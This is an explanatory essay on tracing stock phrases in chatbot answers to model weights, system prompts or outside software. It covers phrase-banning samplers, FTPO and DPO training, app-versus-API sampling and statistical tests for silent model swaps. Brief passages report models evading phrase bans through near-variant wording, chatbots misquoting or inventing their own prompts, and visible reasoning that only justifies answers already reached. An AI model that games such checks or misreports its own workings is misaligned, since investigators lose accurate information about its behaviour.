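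With an opener, the alternative words are much more probable. In the earlier example, "Great" has a probability of 0.6, "The" 0.3 and "Sure" 0.1. At the same strength, the ban lowers "Great" to 0.006, and min-p then removes it. The sampler picks "The" 75% of the time and "Sure" 25%, so the ban eliminates "Great" but raises "Sure" from 10% of these answers to 25%.

At full strength, the sampler removed every banned pattern, and the stories scored slightly higher than before. It also suppressed every "not X, but Y" sentence in another model, which shows that a ban can cover a type of sentence as well as a fixed string. However, the sampler produced text 69% more slowly with 1,000 banned patterns and 96% more slowly with 8,000, although Paech and colleagues regard lists of that size as a stress test.

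A developer can avoid this cost by training the ban into the model. Paech and colleagues took the places where the sampler had gone back and used them as training data. Their method, FTPO, looks only at the token where a banned phrase would start. It makes several alternatives more likely than that token, stops once they are clearly ahead and holds all other tokens close to their original scores. They compared it with DPO on the same data:

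| Gemma 3 12B | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

A language model gave the quality scores, and Paech and colleagues want human readers to check them. Llama 3.3 70B was more fragile, so they trained less of it and removed only 66% of the patterns. Still, the results show that a developer with access to the weights can remove stock phrases without making the text noticeably worse, at least in fiction.

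### What replaces a banned phrase

The removal rates count only the phrases on the list. If a model replaced "voice barely above a whisper" with "voice hardly louder than a breath", the ban would still score 100%. Paech and colleagues mention earlier research in which models responded to a ban by changing the spelling slightly or using closely related forms of the word. According to a comment in their software, further rounds of counting can catch overused phrases that emerge after the first ban. But the settings they published for the list of 2,000 patterns add no new phrases in later rounds, so that experiment did not ban any replacements that emerged.

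There is some evidence that new clichés replaced the old ones only to a limited extent. Paech and colleagues compared the most overused words and phrases of many models and several human authors, and their retrained Gemma was closer to the humans than any other model they tested. That would be surprising if training had merely exchanged one set of clichés for another.

They did not test written instructions, the method that OpenAI and Anthropic use in public. They expect such instructions to work poorly and perhaps to backfire, since an instruction not to mention something also mentions it. *GPT-5.6 dialogue behavior*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, offers anecdotal support. Its writer was tired of fictional characters who keep seizing on each other's exact words, so they described the habit in detail to several models and told them to avoid it and anything equivalent. GPT-5.2 largely complied.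 GPT-5.6 did it less often but kept producing new variants. The comparison rests on 19 outputs, mostly one for each condition, and the person who judged them already expected this result.

Developers who build on Astra have few options besides instructions, because the sampler needs the probabilities of the alternative tokens. OpenAI doesn't provide these when a model reasons before answering, and Astra always reasons first.

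## How to tell a trained habit from a deliberate intervention

A developer can train a sentence into a model on purpose, and a system prompt can produce sentences that nobody wanted. "Trained" and "deliberate" are therefore not opposites, and anyone investigating a stock sentence has three questions to answer:

1. Where does the sentence reside? It may be in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), in a system prompt or in software outside the model.
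2. What put it there? If it is in the weights, the source could be web text, example answers, a reward or some mixture of these.
3. Did anyone intend that wording?

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins was in the model's weights, an unintended result of training that came partly from a reward for playfulness. OpenAI's later ban on goblins in Codex was a deliberate instruction in the system prompt. Claude's closing note after factual questions about suicide falls in between, because Anthropic asked for such a note but left the wording to the model.

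An outsider can often answer the first question with some confidence. A chatbot's answers are much weaker evidence on the second question and almost no evidence on the third.

### What to expect from each location

| Observation | Weights | System prompt | Outside software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactness of wording | Usually several versions, but strong training can produce just one | Varied if the prompt describes a purpose, nearly fixed if it dictates a sentence | Identical, or one of a short list of messages |
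| Higher temperature | More variants and more omissions | More variants and more omissions | Same text |
| App and API | In both, if they run the same model | Only where that prompt is present | Usually only in the app |
| Dependence on topic | Broad, or limited to the kinds of question that training linked with it | Follows the instruction, sometimes spilling over into other topics | Only where the software's trigger applies |
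| Onset | With a new model version, sometimes growing over several | Sudden, on any day | Sudden, on any day |
| Different system prompt | Persists, though an instruction against it can reduce it | Disappears or changes | Persists in the app |

The temperature test can separate a very strong trained habit from a fixed string. Suppose each of an opener's eight tokens has a probability of 99.9%, and a single alternative has the other 0.1%. At a temperature of 1, the opener appears in 99% of answers, so a sample of 100 could easily contain no exceptions. At a temperature of 2, each token's probability falls to about 97%, and the opener appears in only 78% of answers. A fixed string added by outside software would still appear every time.

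For this test, top-p has to be off, because at 0.95 it would bring the opener back to 100%.

Some services don't allow the test. According to Xiaomi's *Model Deprecation*, its MiMo-V2.6 Pro and Flash models always run at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when they reason before answering, whatever the user requests. A trained opener can then look exactly like a fixed string. Wu and colleagues point out that the same temperature can produce different amounts of randomness in two services, so it is safer to compare answers from one service at different settings.

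A sudden change in a chatbot's answers doesn't by itself show whether the developer edited the prompt or released a new model, since both can take effect at once. A new model's habits can also seem to arrive gradually if the developer releases it to a few users at a time. A quick disappearance, as with Grok's remarks about South Africa, is stronger evidence of a deliberate intervention, unless the developer has replaced the model.

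### Sampling the app and the API

Before asking anything, the investigator should write down which model is answering, when, and through which interface. Wu and colleagues also list the system instructions, conversation history, reasoning setting and sampling settings, and they ask testers to note which settings are defaults. If an app doesn't disclose its model, they advise naming only the app and the date. Users in one forum thread they reviewed noted that Grok Bot's model is undisclosed and can change, so its openers aren't reliable evidence about any particular version of Grok.

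When a developer offers both a dated version of a model and one that it keeps updating, the dated version is the better choice. ByteDance, for example, offers a version of its Doubao model dated 15 September 2026 and a separate service that it continues to update.

The next step is to ask at least 100 unrelated questions, once each, in separate new conversations with the app's memory and custom instructions turned off. New questions are better than published test sets because a model trained on a question and an example answer may repeat that answer's opener, which would inflate the count. Karouzos and colleagues checked their 15 test sets against Olmo 3's post-training data and found overlaps of 7% to 30% in six of them.

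The investigator then counts how many first and last sentences match exactly and how many match apart from small changes. Both counts are necessary because a single total that included near matches would be the same for sixty identical sentences as for sixty variations on one offer, and the identical sentences are much stronger evidence that software outside the model added the text.

The tester then sends the same questions through the API without a system prompt. If the developer publishes the app's prompt, as Anthropic does, the tester can send them a third time with that prompt added. A sentence that appears in the app and in the API with the prompt, but not in the API without it, almost certainly depends on the prompt. If it appears only in the app, the cause could be an unpublished instruction, software outside the model or a different model. Alternating between the app and the API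 throughout the test keeps a model change partway through from affecting only one of them.

The last step is to compare topics and releases, which takes a large sample. If one hundred questions are spread evenly over ten topics, a sentence that appears in none of the ten answers about tax could still have a true rate as high as 26% for tax questions. To compare releases, the investigator should ask both versions the same questions. Wu and colleagues recommend treating each question, not each sentence, as the unit when calculating the margin of error, because sentences from one answer are not independent.

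### Two invented results

Suppose a closing sentence appears, word for word, in 98 of 100 app answers and in none of 100 API answers. Zero in 100 doesn't prove that the API never produces it. The highest rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result at the 95% level satisfies

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05$$

which gives a $p$ of about 3%. So the rate is at most about 3% in the API, compared with 98% in the app. If both had the same underlying rate, the chance of all 98 sentences landing on one side would be less than one in $10^{50}$.

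That enormous number rules out chance, but it doesn't show whether the app adds the sentence or runs a different model. To weigh these explanations, we need the probability of the result under each. The probabilities below are invented.

If a prompt or outside software adds the sentence in the app, suppose there is a 50% chance of seeing this pattern. It isn't 100%, because many such additions vary in wording or apply only to some topics. If the sentence is a trained habit, the app and the API must be running different models, which we might give a probability of 10%. One model must also use a single wording almost every time while the other hardly ever uses it, which we might put at 5%. The likelihood ratio is then

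$$\frac{0.5}{0.10 \times 0.05} = 100$$

If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the app adds the sentence is now 99%. But if a release note shows that the app runs its own version of the model, as OpenAI's did for GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, the 10% becomes 100%, the ratio drops to 10 and the probability drops to 91%. Checking the release notes can therefore be more informative than collecting several hundred more answers.

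An offer of more help might appear in about 60 of 100 answers in both the app and the API, in a dozen wordings. A prompt used only in the app can't explain the API's answers, but a hidden prompt in the API could, and OpenAI's API has had one. If 5% of hidden prompts would ask for such an offer, and the rates would match this well in 20% of those cases, a hidden prompt would produce this pattern 1% of the time. If a trained habit would produce it 30% of the time, the pattern favours training by 30 to 1.

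The app's prompt could still be responsible for some of the offers in the app, on top of a trained habit, because with 100 answers from each source, the margin of error for the difference between the two rates is about 14 percentage points.

The dozen wordings are also evidence that the text was not added by software outside the model, although an app could choose among twelve stored messages. Doubling the sample would help distinguish the two, because an app would repeat the same twelve sentences while a model would probably produce new variants.

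In the first case, the investigator still has to distinguish a prompt from outside software. They can ask for an answer in Finnish in the app. A model following an instruction would probably translate its closing sentence, while a stored English message might stay in English. They can also ask the model to finish with a made-up word. If the stock sentence regularly appears after that word, software may be appending it. Neither test is conclusive, because models sometimes ignore requests and apps can store translations. The investigator can also read the two answers without the sentence, since they may share something that kept the software from adding it.

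### When the name stays and the model changes

The comparison depends on knowing which model gave each answer, and a model's name doesn't guarantee that. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026. Wu and colleagues record that the company replaced it at 06:00 China time on 25 September and kept the API name. Anyone who collected answers before and after the replacement would have counted two models as one. The new version was meant to stop the model from repeating the same call to outside software within one response. Xiaomi measured only those repeated calls, so its figures don't show whether openers or closers changed.

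Xiaomi had previously updated an earlier model, MiMo-V2-Flash, without changing its name. *Model Release* lists updates on 12 January and 4 February 2026. With reasoning turned off, the model's score on a creative writing test rose from 78.3 to 86.0 and then fell to 85.0, so the updates probably affected its prose as well as its coding. With the second update, its outputs on four mathematics, coding and science tests were also 13% to 30% shorter.

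Requests sent under an old model name can also go to a new model. Xiaomi scheduled requests for MiMo-V2.5-Pro to go to MiMo-V2.6-Pro from 14 October 2026, a week before the old name expires. The notice gives the time of the switch as 10:00 in one place and 18:00 in another, so even an exact timestamp between those times might not show which model answered. An announced switch is still useful because an investigator can send the same questions to the same name before and after it.

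For unannounced changes, statistical tests can help. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the answers from a service with those from a reference, such as the original weights of an open model or the same service at an earlier date. They collected several answers to each prompt from both sources and measured how similar pairs of answers were. Let $y_P$ and $y'_P$ be two answers from the reference and $y_Q$ and $y'_Q$ two answers from the service, all to the same prompt. The distance between the two sources is

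$$\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y'_P)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y'_Q)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

Here $k$ is a similarity score and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pairs. In the version that worked best, $k$ is based on how many positions have the same token in both answers. In an invented example, two answers from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average. If answers from different sources also match at 12 on average, the distance is $12 + 12 - 24 = 0$. If they match at only 7, it is $12 + 12 - 14 = 10$.

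Even two samples from one model differ a little by chance. To see how much, researchers can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, they conclude that the sources differ.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on pairs of models they knew to be different, using 25 prompts that asked the models to continue a Wikipedia passage. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%. It did much worse at detecting one mild reduction in numerical precision. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it always detected a switch to another model, except within the Llama family. It told the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 apart only 75% of the time. A switch to a closely related model is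 therefore the hardest to detect, and perhaps also the most likely in practice.

The test could also pick up light fine-tuning. After one pass through 1,000 examples, it detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were all about code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. So Xiaomi's fix for repeated calls could well have changed ordinary prose too, including openers, though nobody has shown that it did.

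In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models, at less than a dollar per test. They found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Because the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time, we would expect one or two alarms even if all 31 had matched Meta's weights. Some services were further from those weights than a different model would have been.

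At that level of accuracy, an alarm is stronger evidence of an alteration than a pass is evidence of none. An alarm is about 15 times as likely if the service has a typical alteration as if it has none (0.774 divided by 0.05), while a pass is about four times as likely if the service is unaltered as if it has a typical alteration (0.95 divided by 0.226).

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later applied the same test to "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models. It reports that the outputs of one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from those of the official models on both mathematics and science questions. The results largely agreed with those of a second method, which identifies models from their characteristic answers. The paper adds that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts the researchers used.

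These studies compare repeated answers to the same prompts and don't count framing sentences. An extra opener would still affect the result, because it shifts every later word by a few positions and the answers no longer line up. For the same reason, the test can't distinguish a different model from a different system prompt. Comparing an app that has a system prompt with an API that has none will probably show a difference even if the model is the same. The test is more useful for comparing an API with itself over time, or for comparing the app with the API after adding the published prompt to the API.

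### Open models

An investigator can run an open model's weights directly, with no hidden prompt or filter, which makes the first question easy to answer. The second is much easier to answer if the developer has also released the model's intermediate versions and training data.

Karouzos and colleagues compared versions of Olmo 3 for variety in answers to the same prompt. Those versions could also be used to count openers across prompts. Suppose an opener appears in 1% of the base model's answers, 30% after SFT, 75% after DPO and 76% after reinforcement learning. If 30% of the SFT examples start with it, imitation explains the first rise. If only 2% do, something else must explain that rise, such as the sampling settings or the chat template. The second rise came with DPO, so the preference pairs are the next place to look.

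Researchers have to compare each version with the one its training started from. An opener in Olmo 3's Instruct line, for example, could be left over from the examples used to train Think. The versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning are a useful check, because if they use the opener as often as the others do, the SFT examples aren't needed to explain it.

The prompt format can also affect the comparison, because chat templates can reduce variety by themselves and a base model doesn't need one. Running every version with the same plain question-and-answer layout, and the tuned versions with their own template as well, would show how much the template contributes. Karouzos and colleagues ran every version at a temperature of 0.6, below the 1.0 recommended for the base model. Results at that setting would overstate how often the base model normally uses its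 most common opener.

The investigator can search the training data with a tool built for earlier models from the same developer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds passages of an answer that occur word for word in the model's training data. For OLMo 2 32B, that data consists of 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The system can search them in a few seconds because its index sorts every position in the text alphabetically by what follows it.

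Its display is not well suited to openers, for several reasons:

- It doesn't show every match. It multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each matching passage and keeps the passages with the lowest results, up to about 23 for an answer of 450 tokens. If every token made up a thousandth of the training data, a three-token opener would score $10^{-9}$ and a ten-token passage $10^{-30}$. The display would favour the longer passage, so a short, common opener may never appear unless it forms part of a longer match.
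- It retrieves at most ten documents for each passage, picked at random if there are more. Post-training data make up only 0.035% of the tokens. If 100,000 web pages and 5,000 example answers contained an opener, there would be a 61% chance that none of the ten was an example answer.
- It ranks the documents by how closely they match the question and the answer. But the examples that taught the model to open an answer about sourdough with "Certainly!" could be about anything.

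A direct search avoids these problems. The post-training data for OLMo 2 32B contain only 1.7 million documents, so an ordinary program can count how many of the example answers start with a given phrase, and do the same for the preferred and rejected answers in the DPO pairs.

Exact matching is also a poor way to find closers that change with the topic. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. The tool did well with passages of seven tokens. Beyond 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on how high it ranked the true source, because every new name broke the passage into shorter pieces that occurred in many documents. That test used code, but "If you want, I can explain the survival rates" would break up in much the same way. It is better to search the last sentence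 of each example for "If you want, I can" alone.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match between an output and a training document doesn't mean the document caused the output. The model could have learned the phrase from other documents, or from a reward. A more direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of the base model, one on the original examples and one on the same examples with the opener deleted, and count how often each copy uses the opener. A clear difference would show that the openers in those examples were enough to teach the habit, but not how much the later stages added.

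### Why the chatbot said it, according to the chatbot

Many users ask the chatbot why it keeps opening with praise. The reply can be a useful lead if it quotes an instruction, because the system prompt is part of the model's input. But the model may misquote the prompt or make one up, so an investigator can check by running the same questions without a system prompt and seeing whether the praise disappears.

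A reply about training is much weaker evidence, because the model can't look up the example answers or the rewards that shaped it. "I was trained to be encouraging" is a plausible answer from any chatbot, and the model would probably produce it whether or not it was true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The visible reasoning of some models is not much better evidence. Karouzos and colleagues cite a finding by Lewis-Lim and colleagues that the reasoning of tuned models can justify an answer the model has already reached. Their own result fits this, since switching off Olmo 3's reasoning hardly changed the variety of its answers. So if a model's reasoning contains the line "I should start by praising the question", deleting that line might not change the opener.

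An explanation is worth testing if it leads to a prediction. If a chatbot claims to praise only thoughtful questions, an investigator can ask it 100 thoughtful questions and 100 trivial ones and compare how often it praises each kind.

### Intention

A phrase that a company trained in on purpose can look just like one that got in by accident. Suppose two companies' example answers begin with "Certainly!" 90% of the time, at one because the writers happened to like the word and at the other because a manager told them to use it. If the examples are otherwise the same, the models will be too, and no test of their answers can tell the companies apart. With either model, the word's frequency would vary with temperature, and the word would appear in both the app and the API and remain after a change of system prompt.

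A system prompt is better evidence of intention, because somebody had to write it. But the author may have intended only the general effect, or may not have foreseen where the instruction would apply. An unauthorised change, as xAI reported for Grok, shows one person's intention but not the company's.

Only the developer's records can settle most of the remaining questions. The guidelines for writers and raters would show whether anyone asked for a particular sentence. Reward scores would show whether answers containing it scored higher, and dated copies of the prompts and filters would show what changed on the day it appeared. Server logs would show which model answered each request. When OpenAI traced its models' use of the word "goblin" to the reward for the Nerdy personality, outsiders could see that the word was becoming more common, but only the company could see that its use was concentrated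 in one personality and compare the rewards.

Written records also may not show whether a repeated phrase was intended. A guideline such as "be warm" doesn't show whether its author would have approved of "Great question!" in every answer. Even if no written instruction calls for the phrase, a manager could have asked for it in conversation.

Developers can let outsiders check some of this without releasing internal records, as OpenAI did with its command for running Codex without the instruction about goblins. Asking GPT-5.5 the same 100 questions with and without that instruction would show how the instruction affects the habit, but not where the habit came from.
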